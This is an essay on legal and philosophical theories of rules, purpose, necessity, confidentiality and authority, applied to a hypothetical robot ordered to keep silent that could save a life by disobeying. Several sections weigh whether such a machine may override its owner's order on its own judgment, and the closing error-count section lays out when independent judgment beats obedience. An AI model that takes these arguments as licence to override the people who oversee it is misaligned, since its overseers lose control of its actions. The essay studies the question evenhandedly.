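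Two legal philosophers argued in 1958 about whether judges can apply even a clear rule without asking what it is for. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly bars cars, but it is less clear whether it bars bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In the penumbra, a judge can't use logic alone to decide whether roller skates count as vehicles. He has to choose with some idea of what the law ought to achieve, or his choice will be arbitrary.

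Fuller, his opponent, thought that purpose matters in the core too. Suppose residents want to put a military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck works perfectly, so it is certainly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to say that the rule forbids it. Fuller also imagined a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off upright on a bench at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but isn't asleep yet. Going by the word "sleep", the police should fine the passenger and leave the other man alone. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as claiming that a rule's language can never settle a case by itself.

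"There's a shaft ahead of you" is clearly a remark about the tunnels, so it doesn't fall in the penumbra of the governor's order. On Hart's view, the order therefore forbids the warning, and whether to obey it is a separate moral question. Fuller would ask what the silence was for before deciding what the order required. In Version A, both men could want the robot to shout, but they would have to build it differently. A robot told only to obey the governor's orders, correctly interpreted, would give the warning if Fuller was right about interpretation but stay silent if Hart was.

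### The textualist reply

Many judges, especially in the United States, hold that courts should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words rather than look for its purpose. They object that a judge who corrects the text to serve its purpose takes over the lawmaker's job. Blackstone himself thought that law without equity was hard and disagreeable but still better than equity without law, which "would make every judge a legislator" and produce nearly as many rules as there are judges. He also opposed sending hard cases back to the lawmaker, as the Romans did when they wrote to the emperor, because he thought this was endless and invited favouritism.

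Modern textualists also argue that a law's text records a compromise. Legislators who disagree about what a law should achieve can often still agree on its wording. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court observed that no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs. A judge who goes beyond a law's text to serve its main purpose may give one side something it failed to win in the vote.

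This argument is weaker in the robot's case. The governor made his order alone, so there was no bargain to upset, although he may have weighed several aims himself. Textualists can also be strict partly because their reading of a rule doesn't always decide the outcome. Most make some allowance for absurd results, and a prosecutor can drop a case or a ruler can pardon the offender. Textualists also usually judge events that have already happened, whereas the man at the tunnel hasn't fallen yet.

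### Necessity

The court in Bologna decided that the surgeon had broken no law. A defendant who pleads necessity, by contrast, admits doing what the law forbids but says the circumstances made it right, or at least forgivable. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) gives the example of someone who destroys another person's property to escape from a fire.

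The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), on which many American states have based their criminal law, sets out conditions for the necessity defence in section 3.02. The defendant must believe that the act is necessary to avoid a harm to himself or somebody else. That harm must be greater than the one that the law he broke was meant to prevent. The law must not already contain an exception or defence for that specific situation, and the legislature must not have plainly meant to exclude the necessity defence. Someone who was careless or reckless in causing the emergency, or in judging whether the act was necessary, can't use the defence against a charge for which that carelessness or recklessness is enough.

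If the governor's order were a criminal law, a human servant who shouted in Version A would easily meet these conditions. She would probably meet them in Version B too, because a death is worse than a lost secret. But if the governor had written "not even to save a life", he would have plainly excluded the defence, and she would have to hope for mercy. In Version C, a servant who knew nothing about the people in the gallery could probably still use the defence, unless she had been careless in not suspecting that anyone was there. The defence depends largely on the situation as she believed it to be.

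Courts are much stricter when the defendant has killed someone. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, of murder for killing a third for food when they expected to starve. The Crown then reduced the death sentence to six months in prison. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate the conjoined twins Gracie and Rosie Attard, though the operation was certain to kill Rosie. Gracie had a 94% chance of surviving it, and both girls would have died within months without it. Santoni de Sio points out that the circumstances were unusual, because Rosie's dependence on her sister threatened Gracie's life, Rosie would soon have died anyway, and judges gave permission after hearing from experts.

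He also explains why it matters for machines whether necessity is a justification or an excuse. A justification means the act wasn't wrong in those circumstances, while an excuse means it was wrong but the person isn't to blame, for example because panic overcame her will. Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse, but if it were only that, it could never cover a machine's behaviour, because the programmer decides calmly and in advance. Nobody panicked in the twins' case either, so the law must sometimes accept a harm that people chose after careful thought. The robot's makers could therefore rely on necessity as a justification for letting it shout.

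### The black flag

Purpose and necessity protect people who depart from a rule. With some orders, the law goes further and punishes people for obeying.

On October 29, 1956, Israeli commanders made the evening curfew earlier in a group of Arab villages and ordered the border police to shoot anyone outside after five o'clock. The police told the head of one village, Kafr Qasim, about half an hour beforehand. He answered that hundreds of villagers were away at work and couldn't know about the change. As these people came home, policemen shot them, and almost fifty died. Officers in some other villages let the latecomers through. A curfew can keep people indoors only if they know about it, so shooting the returning villagers didn't serve even the order's own purpose.

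In 1958 a military court convicted eight of the men. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a black flag flies over a manifestly unlawful order, a warning visible to anyone with eyes and a conscience. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier accused of a war crime can plead superior orders only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. He can never use the plea for genocide or crimes against humanity.

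Armies still expect soldiers to obey nearly everything else. The United States *Manual for Courts-Martial* lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it at his own risk. The only exception is for orders that are obviously criminal.

The doctrine therefore fits the tunnel case poorly. If the governor had pointed at the man and said "Don't warn him", the order might well have been manifestly unlawful. But "Say nothing to anyone about the tunnels" sounds like an ordinary household order, and it becomes deadly only through an accident the governor didn't foresee. A soldier or robot that checks each order only once, when it is given, would find nothing wrong with this one.

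Hannah Arendt raised a different difficulty in her book about Eichmann. People recognise the black flag because an unlawful order stands out against the ordinary law around them. Under a criminal regime, she argued, an order not to kill would stand out instead.

### Working to rule

Employees sometimes deliberately defeat the purpose of their instructions by obeying them. When staff work to rule, they follow every regulation exactly and do nothing extra, which slows or stops the organisation. The political scientist James C. Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who protested against the authorities by obeying the whole traffic code, which brought the city's traffic to a halt. The tactic works because people normally ignore the rules that don't help.

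In 1972 British railway workers worked to rule during a pay dispute and said they were only obeying the rule book. The Court of Appeal held that they had broken their contracts. Lord Denning compared them to a driver hired to take him to the station who drives unnecessarily slowly to make him miss the train. Although the driver did take him to the station, as the contract required, Denning had no doubt that the driver had breached it.

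Denning's argument depended on the workers wanting to cause disruption, and the robot doesn't want to. Lord Justice Roskill's argument fits the silence case better. He thought every railway employee had implicitly agreed not to obey instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupted the system he was employed to run. By that standard, a household servant who let a man fall to his death in Version A would be doing her job badly, even if her motives were innocent.

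Custom and law don't always put a rule's purpose above its wording, though. Most drivers feel they should get out of an ambulance's way, even if that means crossing a red light. The British Highway Code advises them to make way while still obeying all traffic signs, and a driver who crosses the stop line at a red light can get a £100 fine and three penalty points. In Germany, everyone must clear a path at once for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren, and a driver may generally edge past a red light to do so if this endangers nobody.

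The British rule is defensible, even though it looks like a case of letter over purpose. Ambulance drivers may pass a red light with care, and they train for it. A startled motorist who rolls into a junction may hit a cyclist or block the ambulance's only way through. British lawmakers trusted ambulance drivers, but not other motorists, to judge when to make an exception. The governor may likewise not have trusted his robot to judge exceptions, but he left behind nobody who was trained to do so.

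### How people judge these cases

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida tested whether ordinary people think about rules more like Hart or more like Fuller. In their first study, 272 volunteers read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs after one of them jumped about, ran and barked at the customers. Each participant then judged four of eight cases. Almost everyone (97%) said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 48% said that a guide dog did, and 7% said that a goldfish did.

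The second study used four rules, which banned shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in class. Two hundred people judged cases where an act broke the letter of the rule, its purpose, both or neither. For example, wearing clean new shoes in the house breaks only the letter of the shoe rule, while walking in with muddy bare feet breaks only its purpose. Participants had an estimated 62% chance of calling an act a violation when it broke only the letter, and a 22% chance when it broke only the purpose. The results were similar among participants with legal training.

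That looks like a victory for Hart, but it depended on how the researchers asked. In a later study, 364 people rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule. Some also had to say whether that person was morally to blame. The average ratings came out like this:

| | Act broke only the letter | Act broke only the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **No question about blame** | 3.46 | 3.54 |
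| **Also asked about blame** | 4.58 | 3.45 |

When people had no separate way to say that the clean shoes were harmless, the rule's wording and purpose counted about equally. They were more willing to say that the shoes broke the rule when another question let them say the shoes were harmless. The researchers offer two explanations, and their results fit either one. The everyday idea of a rule may include both its wording and its purpose, or it may include only the wording, and people answer "no violation" when they mean "no blame".

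Like the guest with muddy feet, the silent robot follows the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. Going by the second study, most people would say that the robot broke no rule, though they might still blame it or its owner. In earlier experiments by Garcia, Chen and Gordon, breaking the spirit of a law affected people's judgments of culpability more than breaking its letter did.

The evidence has gaps. Most participants in the studies of dogs and shoes were Brazilian, and none of the cases involved a death. The researchers also chose examples in which a rule's purpose and ordinary morality pointed the same way. They mention an ambulance driving through the park as a case where the two conflict, because it makes an accident in the park more likely but is probably still right. That would be their closest equivalent to Version B, and they left it for later work.

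People also follow rules that have no evident purpose. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran online experiments with 14,034 participants. In one task, the only rule was to wait at an on-screen traffic light until it turned green. Waiting cost money, and the basic version had no penalty for going early, but more than half of the participants waited anyway. If people feel some respect for rules as such, the foolish pietist may be an extreme case of a fairly common attitude.

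Enforcement is more flexible. Psychologists have studied "phantom rules", official rules that people break all the time. Participants in these experiments thought it more justified to punish someone for breaking such a rule if that person had also behaved badly in some other way. A servant who broke her silence to save a life would probably benefit from the same tendency, since few people would want to punish her.

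### Before the act and after it

Human law can keep its rules strict partly because officials can show leniency after someone breaks one. The judges in Dudley and Stephens upheld the rule against killing, and the Crown then commuted the death sentences of the men who had broken it. Leniency can also weaken a judgment that deserved to stand. In the Kafr Qasim case, successive reductions in the sentences freed all the convicted men within two years.

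Santoni de Sio assumes that a programmer, manufacturer or owner is responsible for what a machine does and can plead necessity as a defence for its actions. An excuse doesn't apply to the robot itself, because panic or threats never overcame its will. A pardon is no use to it either, unless it fears punishment. Only a justification can apply to a robot, because its makers can write one into its instructions beforehand.

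Blackstone thought people could break some laws in good conscience if they accepted the penalty, a choice the robot also lacks. In his view, these laws forbid acts that are wrong only because they are illegal, such as killing a hare without the legal right to hunt. A human servant could likewise disobey the governor's order and accept the penalty.

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen pointed out in 1984 that lawmakers can in effect tell the public that an act is forbidden while telling judges when to be lenient. If everyone knew about the leniency, some people would rely on it too readily. The governor could do the same with a human servant by forbidding her ever to speak, while privately intending to forgive her if she spoke for a good enough reason. This wouldn't work with a robot that must obey, because the robot would stay silent even when it had a good reason to speak.

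## When may people break a duty of silence to save a life?

Many people have a duty of silence much like the robot's. Therapists, doctors, lawyers, intelligence officers and priests all learn things that could save a life, and their work forbids them to repeat what they learn. The exceptions vary a great deal:

| Who must keep silent | What they may do to save a life |
|---|---|
| Therapist in California | Must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger, which may mean warning them |
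| Doctor in the United States | May disclose a serious and imminent threat |
| Lawyer in Minnesota | May reveal what is necessary to prevent a reasonably certain death |
| British intelligence officer | May tell certain officials, but not the press |
| Catholic priest hearing confession | May not reveal anything that would betray the penitent |

Unlike the governor, these professions give reasons for their duty of silence. In *Confidentiality and the Professions*, the philosopher Edwards lists several, including clients' privacy, openness, willingness to seek help and trust in professionals. Privacy matters mainly to the client whose secret it is. The other three also concern future clients, who may hear how a professional treated an earlier one.

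### The patient who said he would kill

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar so that a mental hospital could observe him. The officers picked him up, but he seemed rational to them, and they released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and dropped the plan to commit Poddar. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents when Poddar killed her on October 27.

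This account comes from her parents' lawsuit, which a lower court dismissed. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California let them pursue their claim about the failure to warn, but did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent. Under the ruling, a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded by the standards of the profession, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else.

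The campus police had no duty to warn Tatiana, because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. The therapists did have one with Poddar, and it gave them a duty of silence as well as a duty to protect her.

The majority accepted that patients need to speak freely, but concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Patients often make threats and rarely carry them out, so therapists should not report threats routinely. They should break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and then discreetly, revealing as little as they can.

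The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that some unnecessary warnings are acceptable because other warnings may save lives. The court had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, but a warning doesn't take away the patient's liberty.

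Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He thought that holding therapists liable for dangers they failed to predict would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

### How a duty to warn could cost lives

Justice Clark, who dissented, thought the new duty would cause "a net increase in violence". He argued that some potentially violent people would avoid treatment if they knew a therapist might report them. Others would come but hide their thoughts, and those who did speak would lose the trust that makes treatment work. Therapists would also protect themselves by warning too often or committing harmless patients to hospital. Clark cited an estimate that hospitals already confined as many as twenty harmless people for each one who would become violent.

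He also thought the legislature had already decided the matter. A California statute protected patients' records and allowed only a few kinds of warning, such as those needed to protect senior elected officials. In his view, a therapist who warned Tatiana would have broken that statute, so the court had given therapists conflicting duties. The majority held that the statute didn't apply.

Clark's main argument depends on how many patients the duty to warn drives away from treatment, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that without treatment, sixty patients in a state would each attack someone in a given year. Treatment prevents fifty of those attacks. If therapists must warn the victims, the warnings stop six of the remaining ten. But the duty also drives away a share x of these patients, so nobody treats them or hears their threats. The expected number of attacks is then 4(1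 − x) + 60x, or 4 + 56x. This is below ten only if x is less than 6/56, or about 11%. With these figures, the duty reduces attacks if it drives away one patient in twenty, but increases them if it drives away one in five.

Nobody knew the real share in 1976, and it is still hard to measure because people who avoid treatment don't appear in a therapist's records. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states that had adopted such laws at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. That supports Clark, although 5% seems like a lot for laws that directly affect only therapists and their patients. Other differences between the states may explain part of the increase.

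Clark's argument resembles Version C, in which a shout saves one man but endangers the people hiding in the gallery. Unlike the potential victim the majority considered, the people Clark worried about could not be named, because they would be the victims of patients who never came to treatment.

### Doctors

The federal health privacy rule in the United States allows doctors to warn people of a threat but does not require them to. A doctor may disclose what she knows about a patient if she believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to someone's health or safety. She may tell only people who are reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, including the person in danger. A state can also impose a duty to protect that person, as California did for therapists.

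The patient need not intend any harm. The California court cited decisions from other states, dating back to 1919, that held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. In such cases, silence can directly defeat the purpose of medicine. Clark's worry still applies, because a patient who expects a doctor to tell his family may put off seeing one.

### Lawyers and the young man with the aneurysm

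The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6(b)(1) lets a lawyer reveal a client's information to the extent she reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Most states base their rules on this model. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* has an exception in nearly the same words, and its official comment cites "the overriding value of life and physical integrity" as the reason.

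The comment also explains the purpose of the secrecy. Clients who trust their lawyers tell them embarrassing or damaging facts, so the lawyers can try to talk them out of doing wrong. According to the comment, almost all clients follow the advice. If so, secrecy prevents some harm, and an exception that made clients hide their plans could reduce that benefit.

Until 2001, the model rule let a lawyer break confidentiality to prevent a death only if the death was imminent. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers Competing Obligations*, written when the association dropped that requirement, gives the hypothetical example of a company that has dumped plutonium and won't clean it up. The plutonium may take years to reach the groundwater, so under the old rule the company's lawyer had to keep quiet. Minnesota's comment also doesn't require the harm to be imminent. It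 allows a lawyer to report a client's accidental spill into a town's water supply if there is a present and substantial risk that people will later fall seriously ill.

The lawyer in Minnesota may still decide to say nothing. The comment suggests that she consider her relationship with the client and with the people at risk, and whether she was involved in the matter herself. In Illinois, a lawyer in the same position must tell the authorities, according to the state bar association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*.

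A lawyer can use her conscience to decide whether to act on a permission. A robot without a will can't do this, so its makers would have to turn each "may" into a "must" or a "must not", or give it a rule for choosing.

Another famous case about this kind of silence also arose in Minnesota. In August 1956 two cars collided at a country crossing and two young people died. David Spaulding, who was twenty, was badly hurt. He worked for the Zimmerman family's road construction business, and they were driving him home. He sued the drivers and owners of both cars, and before the trial a doctor hired by the defence examined him.

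The doctor found an aneurysm, a dangerous swelling, in Spaulding's aorta. He told one of the defence lawyers that it "might rupture with further dilatation and this would cause his death." Spaulding's own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers said nothing, and Spaulding settled his claim for $6,500. Nearly two years later, his family doctor discovered the aneurysm during a check-up for the military reserve. Surgeons repaired it, but he suffered a severe and permanent loss of speech, probably because of the treatment.

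Spaulding asked the court to set the settlement aside, and it did so on a narrow ground. Because he was a minor when he settled, a judge had to approve the agreement, and the defence let the judge do so without knowing about the aneurysm. In 1962 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the decision but said that perhaps "no canon of ethics or legal obligation" had required the lawyers to tell Spaulding. Cramton and Knowles (1998), in *Professional Secrecy and Its Exceptions*, point out that he was sixteen days short of his twenty-first birthday when the judge approved the settlement, and conclude that if he had been an adult, he could only have tried suing his own lawyer and doctors.

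The lawyers' silence mainly protected money, so this looks like Version B. Disclosing the aneurysm would have exposed the insurers to a larger claim. In the usual defence of such conduct, as Cramton and Knowles describe it, a lawyer's job is to advance her client's lawful aims against an opponent, and nobody should blame her for doing it. On this view, it was up to Spaulding's lawyer to ask for the report, which he failed to do.

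However, the lawyers never told their actual clients, the Zimmermans and the other family, about the aneurysm or asked what they wanted. Unlike the robot, which can't reach the governor, these lawyers could presumably have telephoned their clients in the week before the trial. We don't know what the families would have said, but the Zimmermans might well have wanted their young employee to live, especially since everyone apparently expected the insurance to cover the claims.

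Silence also probably did not serve the purpose that Minnesota's comment now gives for secrecy, which is to get clients to speak openly. The information about the aneurysm came from a doctor who had examined Spaulding, so a warning would not have made clients less willing to confide in their lawyers, though it might have made insurers slower to order medical examinations. The rule today covers everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, "whatever its source", so in cases like this it covers more than its purpose requires.

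Under the current Minnesota rule, the lawyers could probably have warned Spaulding even if their clients objected, but they would not have had to. To limit the harm such warnings do to clients, Cramton and Knowles argue that if a lawyer reveals something under an exception without the client's consent, nobody should be able to use her testimony about it against the client in court. A client whose lawyer reported poisoned water would then have less reason to regret confiding in her.

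These exceptions apply only while there is still harm to prevent. Cramton and Knowles recount a New York case in which a murder defendant told his lawyers that he had killed two other young women and hidden their bodies. The lawyers found the bodies and kept quiet, even when a parent came to ask about a missing daughter. Speaking would have ended a family's uncertainty, but it would not have saved anyone. The public was furious, but the courts dismissed the criminal charges against one of the lawyers, and the state bar's ethics committee found that the lawyers had been required to stay silent.

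### Officials who must ask first

David Shayler worked for MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, from 1991 to 1996. He then gave about thirty documents to the *Mail on Sunday*, which paid him and published articles based on his information. According to the House of Lords' *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), he said he had wanted to expose illegal and inefficient work that sometimes "risked, and continued to risk, life and limb."

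The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for a present or former intelligence officer to disclose anything about the work without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. For most other officials, prosecutors have to show that the disclosure was damaging or likely to be. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Shayler, R v* (2001) gives several reasons for the difference. Officers need to speak freely to one another, and the public is more likely to believe an insider. If prosecutors had to prove damage in court, they might have to reveal more secrets than the officer did.

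The act lets officers tell certain people about a danger. Shayler could have gone to a minister, a civil servant or the police. He could also have approached the staff of the retired or serving judges who oversaw the service's warrants, or the staff of a committee of members of Parliament. Officers with worries about their work could also speak to a staff counsellor. If officials refused him permission to take his complaint further, he could have asked a court to review the refusal. Shayler's lawyers doubted that these channels worked, and said that someone had warned him not to raise his concerns with the staff counsellor.

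This is close to Aquinas's condition that people should consult a superior if there is time. Shayler had plenty of time, since he had left the service about ten months before the articles appeared, but the robot at the tunnel has no time to consult anyone.

The Court of Appeal held that an officer could in principle plead necessity. It said that a kidnapped spy would almost certainly have a defence if he gave up a secret because his captors threatened to murder his wife or child. At the other extreme, it described a disillusioned agent who claims that "someone, somewhere, might one day suffer" if he keeps quiet. The court put Shayler in the second group, because he couldn't point to any particular event that was about to endanger anyone. The danger had to be imminent, and the people at risk had to be identifiable in advance by description, if not by name, such as those inside a building that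 someone threatened to bomb.

A human servant at the tunnel could easily meet that test, even if the governor's silver were an official secret. The judges said they couldn't imagine a case under the act where the danger came from circumstances rather than from someone's threat, but the man with the lantern would seem to be one.

The Lords then ruled that the act allows no public interest defence for a disclosure, and that this is compatible with the right to free expression, according to *R v David Michael Shayler (2002)* (2002), a note from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. The LCCSA also reports that the Central Criminal Court convicted Shayler in November 2002.

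### The seal of confession

Catholic priests have the strictest duty of the five. Canon law, the law of the Catholic Church, forbids a confessor to betray a penitent by words or in any other way, for any reason. A priest who directly breaks the seal of confession is automatically excommunicated. If Poddar had told a priest in confession what he told Moore, canon law would have forbidden the priest to warn Tatiana or call the police.

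The priest could still have tried to change Poddar's mind. He could also have refused him absolution, the forgiveness a priest gives in God's name, because it requires repentance and Poddar still meant to kill. A therapist can also try persuasion, but if it fails, he may break his silence.

Although Aquinas wanted the citizens to open the city gates, he thought priests should keep the seal of confession. In an early work that editors later used to complete his *Summa*, he considers an objection much like the argument for speaking in Version A. The objection is that confession is secret for the sake of charity, so secrecy should not bind a priest when it works against charity, as when a penitent is leading other people into heresy. Aquinas answers that the priest should look for a remedy that doesn't expose the penitent, such as telling the bishop to watch over his people more carefully.

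Part of his reason is that the priest hears a confession in God's place and doesn't know its contents as an ordinary man would. Someone who doesn't share that belief can still make a practical argument for the seal. A man planning a murder will probably not confess it to a priest who might call the police, so an exception might save very few people, and the priest would lose his chance to dissuade the men who would otherwise have confessed. This is Clark's argument again, and it too depends on how many people would stop talking.

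The religious argument doesn't depend on those numbers. If confession can save a soul, and a soul matters more than a life, then no number of deaths would justify making people afraid to confess. This is a strict ranking, like Asimov's, but it puts saving souls first instead of human safety.

### What people would stop telling

The English judges refused to let Shayler rely on people who might suffer one day, but Clark relied on such people when he argued for silence. There is a reason to treat the two differently, because someone who makes a rule for thousands of therapists has to consider everyone it will affect, most of whom nobody can identify. A person who breaks a rule on his own authority could always claim that doing so will help somebody eventually, so it is reasonable to ask him who is in danger and how soon.

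The robot has no patients or clients to frighten away, but the governor might start keeping things from it. The robot knows about the shaft because someone in the household let it learn about the tunnels. A governor who expected his robot to reveal secrets might keep it out of the tunnels, and then it couldn't warn anybody. He would have no reason to do this in Version A, as long as the robot spoke only to people who were about to fall, but he might in Version B if he cared more about his silver than about strangers. The robot could make that less likely by following the rule for therapists and lawyers and revealing no more than it has to. It could shout about the shaft without mentioning the vault.

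## Why might it still be right to obey?

Therapists and lawyers may reveal a secret to save a life, but they have to judge whether a life is at risk, and people often get this wrong. A robot with the same freedom would sometimes give away the governor's secret when no life was at risk, and over the years it might do more harm than a robot that always kept it. So the governor could have a good reason to allow no exceptions, even if he knew that a man might one day die because of his order.

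### The ruler's answer and the servant's

Schauer imagines a police officer who needs a court order to secretly record a suspect, except in a few listed emergencies, none of which applies. She is sure that the suspect will commit dangerous crimes, that nobody can convict him without a recording, and that making one would do no harm. Even if she is right on every point, Schauer would be reluctant to let her make her own exception, because the rule also covers other officers, who may feel just as sure and be mistaken.

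He calls this the asymmetry of authority. The officer and the person who writes her rules should each do what they think best, all things considered. But the rule-writer expects officers to make more mistakes when they are free to judge, so he should stop them from acting on their own judgment. Both can be acting rationally and morally when she tries to break the rule and he prevents it.

Schauer thinks critics of strict rules focus too much on single cases. If following a rule leads to six mistakes in a thousand decisions and deciding freely leads to ten, he sees nothing immoral in preferring the rule, even though anyone can point to one of the six mistakes that a decision made without the rule would have avoided. He compares such critics to someone who throws double sixes on the first try and concludes that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

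He also gives a reason to obey that doesn't depend on the risk of mistakes. The United States Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress might correctly decide that thirty-five would now be a better test of maturity, but most people would say it has no authority to change the age by itself. Someone could likewise say that a household robot has no authority to decide which of the governor's secrets to keep, even if it would choose well.

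Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, treats this disagreement between ruler and subject as the central problem of law. What people have reason to do can always differ from what they have reason to make their rules require. A correct exception may still not belong in the rule, because people would apply it wrongly more often than rightly. Alexander accepts the odd result that it may be morally good to punish someone who had a good reason to break a good rule.

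Alexander argues that even if people are too fallible to judge single cases, it can make sense to trust them to write the rules, because rule-makers may know more or may be deciding under better conditions. The governor could think about the tunnels for as long as he liked, while the robot must decide in the time it takes a man to walk ten paces.

To close the gap, the governor could say "Obey me unless the reasons for obeying are outweighed". Alexander thinks such a rule would be almost worthless, since it leaves the subject to weigh everything up, as she would have done with no rule at all. Schauer proposed leaving people alone if breaking the rule turned out for the best, and punishing them very severely if it didn't, so that only someone who was nearly certain would take the risk. Alexander objects that this would mean punishing honest mistakes, which people find hard to do. In *The Rules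 of Jurisprudence*, a reply to his critics, Schauer (1991) agreed that the gap is "essentially unbridgeable" and said he had never tried to eliminate it.

A very strict order that is ideal for a human servant may be too strict for a robot that must obey, because the human can still break it in an extreme case. This weakens the argument from asymmetry, but it doesn't show that the robot should be free to judge, because following its own judgement could still turn out worse than following the order.

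### When an order replaces a judgement

Heidi Hurd argued in *Challenging Authority* (1991) that the traditional idea of legal authority seems paradoxical. If it is rational for people to act on the balance of reasons as they see it, an authority that can command them to do otherwise appears to require them to abandon reason. In a later article (2005), she accepted that there are many good reasons to follow rules, but denied that the mere existence of a rule is one of them. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff went further, holding that everyone has a duty to act on their own moral assessment, so nobody can have a duty to obey.

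Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority is the best-known answer to Wolff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes its main test, which Raz called the normal justification thesis. According to this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons herself. For example, if a walker who wants to avoid crevasses on a glacier is likely to avoid more of them by following a guide than by choosing her own way, the guide has authority over her route.

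Raz adds that the guide's directive should replace her own judgement about the route rather than count as one more consideration. The guide has already taken the cracks in the ice into account. If she weighs his instruction against her own view of the cracks, she brings back the mistakes she hired him to prevent.

By this test, the governor's order in Version A binds the robot in most conversations. The order is meant to keep people alive, which the robot presumably has reason to do anyway, and the governor knows better than the robot which remarks send young people looking for the tunnels. It is more doubtful that the order binds in Version B, because Raz thought that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, and few people in the town have any reason of their own to protect the governor's private silver.

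The man with the lantern may be an exception to an otherwise binding order. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The answer is clearly wrong, though it may be out by less than one. Another total may be out by thousands, but nobody will notice without redoing the sum. If orders stopped binding whenever they were greatly mistaken, people would have to redo the authority's reasoning to check each order, and the authority would be no use to them. They can spot a clear mistake without doing that. Raz took no position on whether clearly mistaken orders bind, but he thought authority could still serve its purpose if they didn't.

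If the robot knew it was in Version A, it could see that silence was both a great mistake and a clear one. But it doesn't know which version it is in. In Version C, the order only looks like a mistake, and the robot could discover this only by learning what the governor knew. So for the robot, the apparent mistake is very great but not clear.

The distinction also has an awkward result. Suppose the mason who boarded over the shaft asks the robot whether there is a shaft under his boards. Refusing to answer is clearly pointless, whatever the order is for, because he already knows. A robot that made exceptions only for clear mistakes would therefore answer the mason but let the man with the lantern die.

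Gur (2018) argues that the size of the mistake has to matter too. Even a competent authority will sometimes order something so gravely and obviously immoral that people must refuse, and nobody can list all such cases in advance. Raz's defenders can say that an order has a limited scope. For example, a manager's instructions may override an employee's views about efficiency but not about danger. Gur replies that people can find the limit only by weighing the reasons for and against obeying, which the order was meant to spare them.

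Gur proposes a settled disposition to obey reasonably good laws, which is strong but can give way. If people weighed everything up each time, common biases would distort the result, because people overrate their own abilities, favour themselves, and give too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily. A robot may have no self-interest to protect, but it could still give too much weight to the one man with a lantern it can see and too little to the two hundred people in a side gallery it can't. *Against Deference to Authority* similarly proposes justified habits of obedience as an alternative to Raz's idea that authority replaces judgement.

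Placani (2021) points out that Raz's account also requires people to be able to recognise a legitimate authority. A robot that has never heard the reason for an order can judge the governor only by his record. If his earlier orders turned out well, that is some evidence that this one will too, though they may not have involved a man at the mouth of a tunnel.

### Counting the mistakes

Whether the robot would do better by judging for itself depends partly on how often it would be wrong. Suppose the silence order applies on 10,000 occasions, and on 1% of them (100), someone would die if the robot stayed silent. A robot that uses its own judgement misses 20% of these emergencies, so it speaks in 80. It also wrongly breaks its silence on 2% of the other 9,900 occasions, or 198 times.

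Blind obedience makes 100 mistakes, and judgement makes 218 (20 missed emergencies and 198 wrongful disclosures). On a simple count, the governor should insist on obedience. But the mistakes aren't equally bad. Let L be the harm of losing a life and H the harm of a wrongful disclosure. The 20 people in the missed emergencies die under either policy, so judgement is better if

0.01 × 0.8 × L > 0.99 × 0.02 × H,

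which means that L must be more than about 2.5 times H.

With other error rates, the threshold changes a great deal:

| Occasions that are emergencies | Emergencies missed | Wrongful disclosures on other occasions | Judgement is better if L is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2% | 2.5 × H |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 4 × H |
| 1% | 20% | 10% | 12.4 × H |
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.12 × H |
| 0.1% | 20% | 2% | 25 × H |
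| 0.01% | 20% | 2% | 250 × H |

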